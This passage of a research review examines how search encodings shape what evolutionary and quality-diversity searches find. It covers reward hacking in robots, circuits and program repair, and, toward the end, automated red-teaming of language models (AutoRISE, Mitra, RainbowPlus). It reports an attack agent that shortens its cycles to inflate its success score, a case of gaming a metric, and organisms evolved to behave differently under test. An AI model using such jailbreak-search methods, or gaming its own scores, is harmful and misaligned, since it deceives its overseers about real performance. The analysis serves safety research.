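Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells, in a simulator that used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells. Their time steps were so long that a robot's lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision, and the force that pushed them back out made the robot vibrate across the floor. The team raised the minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed the rule for setting the time step. Because they made all three changes, we cannot tell whether raising the minimum size alone would have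 stopped the exploit. The new minimum also excluded any robot of only a few cells that could move without the exploit, though the system's inchworm-like and horse-like gaits needed larger bodies anyway.

### The evolved radio

Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, describe an exploit in physical hardware. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Conventional designs use a capacitor to set the timing, and the aim was to do without one. The search controlled a real board with ten transistors and a grid of electronic switches, and the genotype determined how the switches connected them. For each candidate, a computer set the switches, took 20 measurements of the output over two milliseconds, and calculated

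fitness = a + k (f_min / f_max) (f_target − |f_target − f|) if f > 60 Hz, and fitness = a otherwise.

Here a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and k is a constant. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket rewards one close to the target. The separate term a rewards any output, even noise. Layzell added it because a network of transistors is extremely unlikely to oscillate by chance, so a search that rewarded only oscillation had no partial progress to select.

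Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. Giving credit for noise had helped the search find oscillators, but it had also rewarded these amplifiers.

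To pick up radio signals, a circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The metal tracks on the board served as the aerial, and an open switch provided the input. Nobody had intended either as a working component, but the phenotype included everything physical that the switch settings could affect. Even some of the successful oscillators depended on their surroundings, and stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

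A digital-only substrate would have made oscillation easy, because loops of logic gates tend to oscillate. The target frequency would have been harder to reach, because gates switch very quickly. If each gate takes ten nanoseconds to switch, a simple loop needs about 2,000 gates to oscillate 25,000 times a second. Digital chips are also made of analogue parts, and a search can use their analogue behaviour. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a chip of logic cells to tell a high tone from a low one. The circuit worked perfectly, but it relied on the laboratory's temperature and on quirks of that chip. When Thompson disabled cells that had no connection to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse.

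Running the whole search in a simulator would have prevented the radio from evolving, since a simulated circuit receives no signals from the room. It might also have ruled out the oscillators that worked, because evolved circuits did not oscillate when the researchers simulated them, even with the stray capacitance they expected on the board. A search inside the simulator might have found different oscillators, but it could also have exploited errors in the simulator, as the swimmers did.

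Bird and Layzell accept that constraints make circuits easier to understand, but object that constraints also exclude unconventional designs. They value the radio as a rare example of a device that built its own new kind of sensor. Someone who only wants an oscillator would probably do better to measure the output for longer than to change the substrate, because longer measurement would penalise unsteady signals without excluding any circuit.

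### Faulty scores and tests

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving their source code. It rearranges, copies and deletes whole statements, and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, credit it with showing that a search could generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted.

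Almost any encoding for programs can express "return an empty list", so a different one would probably have had the same problem. A specialised encoding could avoid it by allowing only steps that compare two entries and swap them if necessary. These steps never remove a number, so any output that is in order is the input correctly sorted. But this encoding would exclude sorting methods that build new lists, and it would be useless for repairing most other software. A much simpler fix would be to test that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

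Work on other bugs suggests that weak tests cause problems under very different encodings. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found that the overwhelming majority of patches reported for GenProg and two similar systems were incorrect. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, which can only remove functionality, and report that it produced at least as many patches that passed the tests, and at least as many correct patches, as each of the three systems.

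Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, came closer to a controlled comparison. They studied 69 real bugs using 16 versions of the search space used by two newer repair systems. The versions differed in the kinds of edit allowed and the number of statements a patch could target. Only 24 of the bugs had a correct patch in any version. For most of the programs, there were typically hundreds or more incorrect patches that passed every test for each correct one. For PHP, which had at least ten times as many tests as any other program, the ratio was only tens to one. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to the tests, though the programs also differed in other ways.

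Larger search spaces contained correct patches for more bugs, but the patch-generation systems often found correct patches for fewer, because testing took longer and incorrect patches that passed the tests often turned up before the correct one. This is a rare study that varies part of the representation and also counts a form of reward hacking. However, the systems searched for one acceptable patch per bug rather than a varied collection.

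Fitness functions for simulated creatures had similar faults. Sims scored walkers by their average speed over ten seconds, and the search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Krcah, using a different simulator, scored jumpers by how far their lowest block rose from the ground. Some jumpers were long poles that toppled and swung their feet into the air, which earned them nearly ten times the usual score. A height limit would have reduced the benefit of falling but also excluded tall creatures that really walked or jumped. Sims instead let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

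In another case, digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, evolved to behave differently when tested. Charles Ofria wanted to remove every mutation that made them copy faster. His system tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied faster than its parent, but copying speeds eventually rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop copying. When Ofria randomised the inputs, organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying, so some still passed the test. Removing the organisms' ability to read inputs would have prevented them from recognising the test, but also from performing those tasks. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the main population.

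### Restrictions that did not hold

Removing an option does not always remove the behaviour it supported. In one follow-up experiment, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so it could not open or close, then used MAP-Elites to find ways for the arm to move a small box to many different places on a table. They expected only clumsy pushing. The search found a way to hit the box so that it forced the gripper open and became stuck between its fingers, which let the arm carry it almost as before. This was harmless, but a designer who had disabled the gripper for safety would have been wrong to rely on that precaution.

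In a similar case with a welcome result, Cully and colleagues searched for ways a six-legged robot could walk. They expected the archive cell for gaits in which no foot touches the ground to stay empty, but the search filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. An encoding that kept the robot upright would have ruled out this gait, which might be useful to a robot with damaged feet.

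### How much the cases can show

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers had little reason to submit runs in which a flawed simulator or score led to no exploit, so the collection cannot show how often such flaws matter. Lehman and colleagues infer from the number and variety of the stories that surprises are common. This is plausible, but they also suggest a survey to measure how common. Scientific papers are no better a guide, because researchers usually report the final successful experiment and leave out the exploits they fixed before it.

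Exploits that nobody noticed are also missing from the collection. Many of the recorded ones looked absurd on video or had suspiciously high scores. A robot that walked normally but gained 5% from a simulator error would probably have attracted no attention, and such exploits may depend on quite different features of the representation.

None of the anecdotes includes a control run with a different encoding. Nobody reports running the tic-tac-toe player with bounded outputs against the same opponents, or raising the minimum size of the soft robots without also changing the simulator. Claims about what another encoding would have done therefore rest on how each exploit works. They are better supported for a tight limit on board coordinates, which rules the exploit out, than for larger body parts, which only make the exploit harder.

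## Controlled comparisons of encodings in evolved robots and shapes

Several research groups have compared different encodings on the same task, a control that the case reports lack. Most evolved simulated robots, and one evolved building shapes. They measured how well candidates scored, how varied they were and how much mutation changed them. None counted unsafe behaviours, so their results are only indirect evidence about reward hacking.

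### Gaits for legged robots

Every early experiment with MAP-Elites, including Cully and colleagues' search for gaits, used a directly encoded list of numbers. Tarapore, Clune and colleagues (2016) tried more advanced encodings on a legged robot in *How do different encodings influence the performance of the MAP-Elites algorithm?* One of these, HyperNEAT, stores a small neural network that is used to set up the larger one controlling the robot. The small network takes the positions of two neurons in the larger network as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them. A single mutation can therefore change every connection in the controller. Another encoding, the single-unit pattern generator (SUPG), uses the same kind of small network to produce a repeating movement for each joint.

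The encoding was critical to the results. Direct encodings filled the archive more easily and generally gave fitter solutions, according to the summary in *On the Suitability of Representations for Quality Diversity Optimization of Shapes* (Scarton and Hagg, 2023). Tarapore and colleagues think the differences probably come from locality, here meaning the chance that one mutation leaves the behaviour similar. This fits how MAP-Elites works. If ten of a gait's 20 children land in its own cell, the search gets ten attempts to improve that gait, compared with one attempt if only one child lands there. But the encodings differed in more than locality, so this explanation is likely but not demonstrated.

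Generative encodings can do well on such robots. An earlier study, *Evolvability signatures of generative encodings* (Tarapore and Mouret, 2014), compared five encodings on a six-legged robot by recording how both behaviour and fitness changed after a mutation. SUPG, a generative encoding, came out best by this measure.

In *Automating Damage Recovery in a Legged Robot*, Pouroullis, Blore and colleagues (2025) ran MAP-Elites with five kinds of controller on a simulated six-legged robot. Each run had 40 million evaluations. The scores below are normalised QD-scores for archives of four sizes, each averaged over 20 runs.

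| Controller | Encoding | 5,000 cells | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (NEAT) | direct | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Neural network (HyperNEAT) | generative | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SUPG | generative | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Preset foot paths with adjustable settings | direct | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Linked oscillators | generative | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

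The directly encoded network scored higher than the generative one at every size, but its lead shrank from 0.25 at 10,000 cells to 0.05 at 40,000. The direct version could add neurons and connections during the search, while the generative version had a fixed layout, so the encoding may not account for the whole gap. The adjustable foot paths scored below two of the three generative controllers. Performance evidently depends as much on what the numbers in a genotype control as on whether the encoding is direct.

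Pouroullis and colleagues also took two precautions against harmful gaits. Their evaluator stopped the simulation and gave a score of zero if the legs collided or the body hit the ground. They limited SUPG to one cycle per second, because it can produce faster rhythms that overload the motors. SUPG was the only one of the five controllers that needed this limit, which is a rare example of designers using the encoding itself to remove a hazard. They measured gait speed and QD-score, but not how often each encoding triggered the zero score, which would have been direct evidence on how encodings affect unsafe behaviour.

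### Building shapes

Scarton and Hagg tested whether direct encodings also do best outside robotics. They searched for rough building layouts on a grid of 11 by 14 squares, each either empty or holding a block three, six or nine metres high. Layouts scored higher when less built-up area faced the incoming cold air, a measure that stood in for an airflow simulation and took less computation. The behaviour descriptors were the total built area and the number of separate buildings. Each encoding had ten runs of 500,000 new candidates.

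| Encoding | What the genotype stores | Coverage | Average fitness | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | the height of every square | 0.86 | 0.411 | 90.4 |
| Dictionary | a ready-made block for each group of squares | 0.90 | 0.409 | 94.0 |
| Parametric | positions and sizes of a fixed number of rectangles | 0.69 | 0.416 | 73.9 |
| Pattern-producing network | a small network that computes each height from the square's coordinates | 0.98 | 0.420 | 104.9 |
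| Cellular automaton | a starting square and a rule for how heights spread from it | 0.98 | 0.307 | 76.8 |

Judging by the figures, the archive had 256 cells. The pattern-producing networks and cellular automata each filled 250 of them in every run. Two different encodings would be unlikely to stop at the same number by chance, so probably no layout fits the last six cells. The direct encoding can express every layout but filled only about 220 cells, so about 30 of its cells were empty only because the search had not found layouts that fit them. Comparing encodings is therefore one way to tell an impossible behaviour from one that a search has missed.

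The dictionary encoding can express exactly the same layouts as the direct one, and it filled about ten more cells on average. The gap is no larger than the usual variation between runs, but any real difference must come from how easily the search could reach those cells. The parametric encoding uses a fixed number of rectangles and can never form more separate buildings than that, so cells for higher building counts would stay empty however long the search ran.

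Although their coverage was equal, the encodings occupied partly different regions of a map that placed similar layouts together. The cellular automata reached areas that the others did not, though mostly with poor scores. By Scarton and Hagg's measure, layouts from the cellular automata were about 65 times as diverse as those from the direct encoding. This ratio overstates the contrast, because the measure grows with roughly the tenth power of the number of squares that differ. Pairs of layouts from the cellular automata differed in about one and a half times as many squares as pairs from the direct encoding.

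### Why the robot and building results disagree

The length of the direct genotype is probably part of the answer. Cully and colleagues' direct encoding of gaits had 36 numbers, most of which affected a whole leg. The building genotype has 154 numbers, each of which sets the height of one square, and a mutation changes a height by only one level. If all four heights are equally likely at the start, nearly every random layout has between about 100 and 130 built squares. Reaching a cell for almost empty plots then takes a long series of mutations. Changing one weight in a pattern-producing network can clear most of a plot. Scarton and Hagg found that encodings with shorter genotypes usually had higher coverage, although genotype length made little difference to fitness.

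The large jumps caused by low locality would also do little harm in the building search but a lot in the robot search. Any arrangement of blocks counts as a layout, and the search computes both descriptors directly from it. A gait, however, has to keep a robot upright and moving for several seconds, so a large random change usually ruins it.

Generative encodings can also behave quite differently from one another. Pattern-producing networks did best on buildings but badly on robots whose bodies evolve along with their controllers. Veenstra, Hart and colleagues (*Comparing encodings for performance and phenotypic exploration in evolving modular robots*, 2019) found that these networks were significantly outperformed by both a direct encoding and L-systems, which are rewriting rules that can grow plant-like shapes.

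Thomson, Hart and colleagues looked for the reason in *Understanding fitness landscapes in morpho-evolution via local optima networks* (2024). They ran repeated hill-climbing searches with the same three encodings, disturbed each search whenever it stopped improving, and recorded where it got stuck. Searches with pattern-producing networks met many poor designs that no small change improved and that were hard to escape, while searches with L-systems moved on more easily.

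The choice of mutation operators may also have contributed, and Scarton and Hagg concede that theirs may have favoured some encodings. They tuned each encoding's settings before the comparison and found that the direct encoding was the most sensitive to its settings. Nobody has run both sets of encodings on both tasks, so the relative importance of these explanations is unknown.

### A matched comparison

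Saad Saoud (2026), in *The Cost of Becoming*, removed several of these differences. Every genotype had 34 numbers and every controller had 34 settings. All versions used the same starting genotypes, mutation, crossover, training environments and budget of 5,760 evaluations per run.

The direct encoding used the 34 numbers as the controller's settings, within fixed bounds. The developmental encoding used them to set the starting state of a simulated growth process, in which parts of the controller repeatedly influenced their neighbours before the settings became final. Each encoding had 30 runs, paired by starting genotype. The table gives medians.

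| Measure | Direct | Developmental |
|---|---|---|
| Best final fitness | 1.61 | 1.48 |
| Diversity of the final population | 2.03 | 3.08 |
| Diversity among the mutants of one parent | 1.12 | 1.54 |
| Share of mutants that still scored above zero | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Locality | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Fitness of a crossover child minus its parents' average | −0.16 | −0.77 |

Locality here is the correlation between a mutant's genotypic and phenotypic distances from its parent. The difference in final fitness could be chance, but the other differences are clear. The growth process amplified small changes, which made the population more varied and good controllers harder to inherit. This affected crossover most, because numbers that worked well together in one parent interacted differently when combined with numbers from the other. Both genotypes were the same length, so length cannot explain the extra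 variety.

The gain in diversity may not mean that the robots moved in more varied ways. Diversity was measured on the phenotype, here the list of controller settings, and two quite different lists can make a robot move in much the same way. The search also carried over only the top 5% of each generation unchanged, so the final population was mostly new children, and its higher diversity may partly be the same loss of locality measured again. Saad Saoud did not use MAP-Elites, so there are no coverage figures, and the experiment covered only one growth process on one simulated robot.

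The fall in working mutants from 91% to 65% does not suggest more reward hacking, because a mutant that scores below zero is a poor walker, while a reward hack scores well by definition.

The growth process also compensated for some early damage. Saad Saoud set part of the developing controller to zero at different times. This reduced fitness by only 0.001 when done early, but by 1.39 when done near the end. Editing an early stage of such a process to block a behaviour might have just as little effect.

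### Traits that nobody rewarded

Encodings also influence properties that the evaluator does not measure. In *Constrained by Design*, Miras (2021) evolved the bodies and controllers of modular robots, using either pattern-producing networks or L-systems. Each of the 20 runs per encoding selected for new body shapes in the first 50 generations and for speed in the next 100. The score depended only on how fast a robot moved in the right direction over 30 seconds.

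The L-systems mostly produced long "snakes" that rolled over their own bodies, while the pattern-producing networks mostly produced cross-shaped "spiders" that rowed or walked. In a typical run, the snakes were more than three times as fast. But rolling sometimes knocked a robot's head, which held the processing board, against the floor. When Miras doubled the test to 60 seconds, the snakes were also about 2 cm per second slower on average, while the spiders' speed hardly changed.

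If the aim was a robot that keeps moving, the snakes came close to reward hacking, because they did well on the short test and worse afterwards. Miras instead treats the result as a trade-off between speed and stability. This is still the closest these experiments come to comparing encodings on an undesirable behaviour that the score failed to penalise. Someone comparing only speeds would have chosen the encoding with the worse behaviour.

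Spiders and large snakes seem to have different origins. Miras counted which shapes appeared most often during the first 50 generations, when the search rewarded novelty rather than speed. Spiders were already among the most common shapes from the pattern-producing networks. A random network often gives nearly the same output for every position, and if that output is "joint", the result is a spider. Spiders thus resemble the common RNA shapes that spread because they arrive first. Large snakes were not among the most common shapes from the L-systems, so selection for speed probably accounts for them.

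To reduce the biases, Miras had each parent produce several children and kept the one whose body was most similar, but not identical, to the parent's. This raised locality without changing the encoding. Some L-system runs then produced walking robots with several limbs, which had not happened before. The pattern-producing networks still produced mostly spiders. Speed fell with both encodings, but Miras had also removed crossover and raised the mutation rate, so the cause is unclear.

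Miras suggests that designers could use such biases deliberately. A robot that carries water needs a steady gait, and an encoding that tends to produce steady robots may be easier to set up than a score that measures steadiness. The encoding would make steady robots more likely but wouldn't guarantee them. The pattern-producing networks could also make snakes, and a four-jointed snake was their third most common shape in the run that Miras illustrates. The experiment compares two complete implementations, including how each starts and mutates, so another version of the same encoding might have different biases. In related work on the same robots, even a direct encoding showed a similar bias towards a few body shapes.

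### Encodings learned from earlier finds

A search can also learn its encoding from the solutions it has already found. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2020), in *Discovering Representations for Black-box Optimization*, trained a neural network to compress each solution in a MAP-Elites archive into a few numbers and then reconstruct the solution from them. They used the reconstructing half of the network as an encoding. The task was to place the end of a jointed arm in each of 1,950 areas while keeping the joint angles as similar as possible.

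On a 20-joint arm, the team first tried a variation operator that averaged each solution with its rebuilt version. The search improved quickly and then stalled. After a million evaluations, its archive was worse than that of plain MAP-Elites because the operator kept recombining existing solutions. Adding ordinary mutation solved the problem. On arms with 200 and 1,000 joints, the two operators together did far better than mutation alone.

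Once the encoding had been trained on a full archive, a new search using it filled the archive again in only about 10,000 evaluations. Gaier and colleagues also gave the encoding to a different optimiser whose only objective was for the arm to reach a target. The solutions still had similar joint angles, even though this was no longer scored, because the encoding had picked up a bias towards them from its training examples.

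Similarly, an encoding trained on gaits that exploit a simulator error would probably make similar gaits easy to find, even after someone corrected the score. Removing the exploits before training should make them harder to find, but not impossible, because a blend of two safe solutions can behave in a new way and a useful search also needs ordinary mutation. If people looking for failures used an encoding learned from known ones, it would produce many variants of those failures and could miss every other kind.

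### Several encodings in one archive

Because different encodings reach different layouts, Scarton and Hagg also put all five into one archive, starting with 20 candidates per encoding. A child kept its parent's encoding, but candidates with different encodings competed for the same cells on score alone.

The shared archive worked well by the usual measures. It filled 250 cells and reached a QD-score of 103.5, almost equal to the 104.9 of the pattern-producing networks alone. Those networks were the best single encoding, but they died out in eight of the ten shared archives and held 4.4% and 52.4% of the other two. The direct encoding died out in seven. In most runs, the dictionary encoding filled about half of the archive, and the parametric encoding and cellular automata filled nearly all the rest.

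The likely cause is the pattern-producing networks' slow start. On their own, they needed close to 1,000 generations to overtake the other encodings' QD-scores, but in the shared archive the others had mostly displaced them after about 100. The grid preserves unusual behaviours but doesn't reserve cells for unusual encodings, and because parents come only from the archive, an encoding that loses its last cell can have no more children.

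This matters for failures that only a slow encoding can easily reach. The building score counted only the area facing the cold air, so a layout could score well and still funnel a dangerous wind between two towers. Suppose only the pattern-producing networks were likely to produce such a layout, and only after several hundred generations. Most of the shared archives would have lost those networks before then, and neither the coverage nor the QD-score of the finished archive would have shown that anything was missing.

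A failure of this kind would also appear in some runs and not others. If the slow encoding has a one-in-five chance of surviving, there is about a 41% chance that four runs in a row will all lose it, and the fifth may be the run in which it takes over half the archive. Ten runs are too few to estimate the chance of survival precisely, and they would be consistent with anything from about 3% to 56%.

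Scarton and Hagg suggest protecting slow encodings or starting with a less rigid archive, so that early candidates do not overwrite each other. Giving each encoding its own archive is simpler. Splitting the same budget five ways would have given the pattern-producing networks 10,000 generations, ten times what they needed to overtake the others. People looking for failures should then keep all five archives, because merging them by score could still let a safe layout replace a dangerous one in the same cell.

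### From varied behaviour to unsafe behaviour

Finding no exploit with one encoding does not show that the task has none. Any of the 30 or so building cells that the direct encoding missed could have contained a dangerous layout. Miras's robots suggest that an encoding can also change important properties that the score does not measure.

It is less certain that an encoding with higher coverage will find more failures. If a failure were equally likely to belong in any of the 250 cells that layouts can fill, the direct encoding would fill the right cell 88% of the time and the pattern-producing networks would fill it every time. But the archive might keep a harmless layout in that cell instead of the failure. To conclude that higher coverage finds more failures, one must also assume that the descriptors separate dangerous candidates from harmless ones, or that the dangerous ones score higher.

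These results also do not show that encodings with high locality are safer, since high locality helps a search refine weak exploits as well as intended solutions. None of these experiments provides evidence about where exploits lie relative to the starting candidates, which would be needed to support that conclusion. One could get this evidence by running several encodings in a simulator with a known error, such as the one behind Sims's twitching swimmers, and counting how many runs with each encoding exploit it.

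Applying these results to prompts and programs also assumes that mutations work similarly there. Nearly all the mutations in these experiments were small random changes, whereas a language model can make a large change to a program without breaking it. Low locality may therefore do much less harm when a language model makes the mutations, and the encodings could rank differently.

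## Experiments that vary what a red-teaming search may change

Automated red-teaming offers more direct evidence than evolved robots do, because its evaluators count harmful replies. Several recent experiments change what the search may edit, or how it makes new prompts, and compare the results on the same target model. Most report how often the prompts succeeded, but few report whether changing the settings uncovered different kinds of failure. A success rate alone cannot show this, because it also rises when a search exploits one known weakness more reliably.

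### Levels of search

Some searches change a prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, guided either by the target model's gradients or by mutation and selection. Others have a language model rewrite the whole prompt. A search can also change a library of strategies, which are general descriptions of attacks that a language model turns into prompts. At the highest level, the search changes a program that generates the tests.

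| Level | What the search alters | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | pieces of one prompt | the search procedure |
| Whole prompts | the full text of a prompt | the instructions for rewriting it |
| Strategy library | descriptions of strategies | the code that turns them into prompts |
| Test-generating program | that code as well | the targets, judges and scoring |

Every prompt is a sequence of tokens, so a token-level search could in principle produce any prompt that the other searches produce. In practice it would hardly ever do so, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of 20 tokens, and nearly all are gibberish. Searching at a higher level mostly changes which prompts a single mutation is likely to produce. One edit to a program can alter every prompt it generates, much as one mutation in a generative encoding can alter a robot's whole gait.

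### Parameters, a library or the whole program

Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, compared three editable surfaces within one system. An AI coding agent edits a Python file that starts with nine techniques for writing attack prompts. Fixed code then runs the file for up to five minutes against the target, here OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and three judge models from different companies vote on each reply. The agent studies the results, keeps the edit if the score rose and otherwise undoes it. The score is

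S = 0.6 × success + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + harm categories + targets).

Success is the share of prompts that drew a harmful reply. Diversity measures how much the prompts in one cycle differ from each other, and novelty is the share of prompts that do not closely resemble any from the previous three cycles. The last two terms are the share of the eight harm categories with at least three successes and the share of targets with at least one success.

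Each arm of the experiment ran for 30 cycles from the same starting file. In one arm, the agent could change only numbers in the file, such as how often to use each technique. In the library arm, it could also rewrite the existing text and add techniques described in plain language. In the last arm, it could change anything in the file.

| | Parameters only | Library | Whole program |
|---|---|---|---|
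| Success in the first cycle, before any edits | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Average success, cycles 18–30 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Success in the best cycle | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Average score, cycles 18–30 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

Gautam and colleagues conclude that each expansion of the editable surface made new kinds of attack possible. However, they give a log of only one run per arm, and results from single cycles were very noisy. In the first cycle, all three arms ran identical code, yet their success rates differed by up to 13 percentage points. The parameter arm stopped changing its settings after cycle 17, but its success rate still varied between 0.36 and 0.55. Averaging 13 cycles removes most of this noise, so the late differences between the three runs are real. Those differences may still be partly due to luck in which ideas the agent tried early, and only repeated runs could show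 how much.

The library and whole-program arms differ in their average success rates, but their best cycles, at 0.83 and 0.85, are practically the same. If a cycle has 50 prompts and a true success rate of 0.8, chance alone typically moves the result by about six points. The library arm could therefore reach about the same success rate as the whole-program arm, but its success rate fell back to 0.60 by the last cycle.

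The whole-program arm was also faster. Its first edit raised success from 21% to 50%, a level that the library arm reached only after several cycles. But that edit reused ideas from earlier AutoRISE runs, including new functions that the library arm's rules would have forbidden. The head start shows that an agent can apply more of what it already knows when it can edit more of the program, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent without that experience would discover.

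On GPT-4.1, the larger surface probably made successful prompts more likely rather than making new ones possible. With it, the agent wrote eight functions that assemble prompts from interchangeable parts, which neither of the other arms allowed. But a language model following a library description could in principle write any of the resulting prompts, though probably less often and with less variety.

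### Settings that can raise the score

An agent that can edit how its prompts are judged could raise its score without finding anything. Gautam and colleagues list "judge thresholds" among the settings the parameter arm could change, but the instructions for that arm allow it to change only the limits on prompt length. The judges and the scoring code were in a file that no arm could edit. If the instructions are accurate, the agents could not make the judges more lenient.

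They could still change which prompts counted towards the success rate. The agent in the whole-program arm found that the first 24 prompts of a cycle succeeded more than 90% of the time, while late ones succeeded only about half the time, so it shortened the cycle to three minutes. Suppose a full cycle has 60 prompts, of which the first 24 succeed 90% of the time and the other 36 succeed 50% of the time. The full cycle gives about 40 successes, a rate of 66%. Stopping after 24 prompts raises the rate to 90% but gives only about 22 successes. This is a mild form of reward hacking, since red-teaming is meant to find failures but the score measures the share of attempts that succeed.

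The whole-program arm had another advantage because only its agent could edit the code that picks a harm category, so it could attempt difficult categories less often. The library and whole-program agents could also reword the description of each harm, so the three arms may not have asked for equally harmful help. Some of the gap in success could come from these freedoms rather than from better attacks.

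Gautam and colleagues tested the judges on 1,100 replies that people had labelled. With the first set of instructions, only 67% of the replies the judges called harmful were actually harmful, because the judges often mistook discussion of a topic for harmful help. Revised instructions raised this to 91%. A search guided by the first version might have filled up with prompts that made the target discuss dangerous subjects harmlessly.

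### Whether the kinds of failure changed

Subtracting the success term from the published average late score gives a rough measure of variety, namely the points earned for diversity, novelty and coverage, out of a possible 0.40. The parameter arm earned 0.28, the library arm 0.24 and the whole-program arm 0.25. By these measures, the arms that could edit more produced more successful prompts but not more varied ones.

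Novelty was hard to sustain in both of the larger arms. In the library arm, it dropped from 0.675 in cycle 11 to 0.233 in cycle 15. Each new technique restored it for a cycle or two before the prompts became repetitive again. In the whole-program arm, it rose and fell, stalling at 0.175 late in the run before recovering to a peak of 0.375 in cycle 28, after the agent added another function for building prompts. The diversity and novelty scores compare the meaning of the prompts, not the harm in the replies, so similar prompts could still expose different harms. But coverage of harm categories changed little too. The parameter and library arms each covered seven of the eight categories in their best cycles. The whole-program arm sometimes covered all eight, though its agent attributed this partly to chance.

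The agents had little reason to look for missing categories, because covering one more of the eight added 0.0125 points to the score, the same as raising the success rate by about two percentage points. In a separate 36-cycle run against four models, one harm category produced no successes.

A second run, against two models with stronger safeguards, is better evidence that editing the program can change what a search finds. The seed techniques succeeded only 1–2% of the time, and about 100 cycles of changes did not reliably raise the success rate above 5%. The agent then wrote code for two new techniques that build prompts directly, without the language model that normally writes them. These two techniques produced 97% of the successful prompts in the full 150-cycle run. In the 36-cycle run, three of the nine seed techniques had produced 90%.

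After 100 cycles of the harder run, both targets still looked nearly immune. The agent could edit the whole program from the start, so the delay came from the search and not from a limit on what the agent could express. It is uncertain how much the larger surface contributed, because these targets had no library arm and the agent's instructions included hints for attacking well-defended models. The successes were also unreliable. When Gautam and colleagues sent the finished set of prompts again, about 29% worked on one target and 43% on the other.

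### Choosing from a fixed menu

Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, instead restricted the genotype to a few choices. Each attack has one of six main strategies, an optional second strategy, one of six obfuscation settings (including none) and a persona. Fixed code turns these choices into a prompt. The main strategies and obfuscation settings give 36 combinations.

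This makes the results easy to read because every successful prompt comes with a label, so a safety team can group similar attacks and compare models in a six-by-six table. Mutation also always produces a well-formed prompt, whereas random changes to tokens usually produce nonsense. Mitra presents these as advantages over token-level search but did not test that or any other genotype for comparison, so the experiment cannot show which approach would have found more failures with the same number of prompts.

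The menu also makes some attacks impossible. The search cannot add a seventh strategy or reword the templates. It cannot hold a real conversation either, because its "multi-turn" option only makes a single message look like part of one. Such a search could have used the two techniques that worked in the harder AutoRISE run only if the designer had thought of them beforehand.

Mitra sorted the prompts by main strategy, obfuscation and six ranges of length, which gives 216 cells. The search filled only 36 of them (16.7%), but that may be the most it could fill. There are 36 combinations of strategy and obfuscation, and each can fill only one cell if its prompts always fall in the same range of length. So few combinations hardly need an evolutionary search. With 30 prompts in each of 30 generations, Mitra tested 900 prompts on most targets, enough to try every combination 25 times.

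The evaluator caused a further problem. It checked replies for phrases typical of refusals and gave 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous reply and 0.8 or 1 for compliance. One of the four targets scored 0.4 on every strategy. MAP-Elites replaces a stored prompt only with a higher-scoring one, so for this target the first prompt in each cell was never replaced. Choosing parents by score had no effect either, because all the scores were equal, so the search became random sampling from the menu.

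Mitra suggests that the target's vague refusals left the search with no differences in score to guide it, and that a larger budget might help. More generations seem unlikely to help if every combination earns the same score. A judge with a finer scale might, since some ambiguous replies may have come closer to compliance than others. A uniform score of 0.4 is weak evidence that a model is robust, because it could equally result from a judge too coarse to distinguish between replies.

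Mitra checked 50 replies by hand and estimated that the judge misclassified about 12%, mostly by recording ambiguous replies as refusals. Every prompt used the same generic placeholder instead of a real harmful request. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the experiment compared ways of asking and could not show which kinds of harm each one brings out.

### More mutations per round

The variation operator can change while the genotype stays the same. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) extends Rainbow Teaming, which stores prompts in a grid of harm categories and attack styles. In each iteration, the system picks a stored prompt and a target cell, and a language model writes several new versions of the prompt for that cell. The system drops versions that are too similar, tests the rest and keeps every one that a judge rates above a threshold, so one cell can hold many prompts.

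Dang and colleagues tested how the number of new versions affected the results by running 50 iterations with five settings against Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model. The figures are averages of three runs, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Versions per iteration | Versions written | Prompts stored | Success among stored prompts | Successful prompts per 100 written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
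| 1 | 50 | 14 | 80.4% | 23 |
| 5 | 250 | 67 | 81.9% | 22 |
| 10 | 500 | 120 | 90.8% | 22 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 277 | 90.2% | 25 |
| 30 | 1,500 | 429 | 87.3% | 25 |

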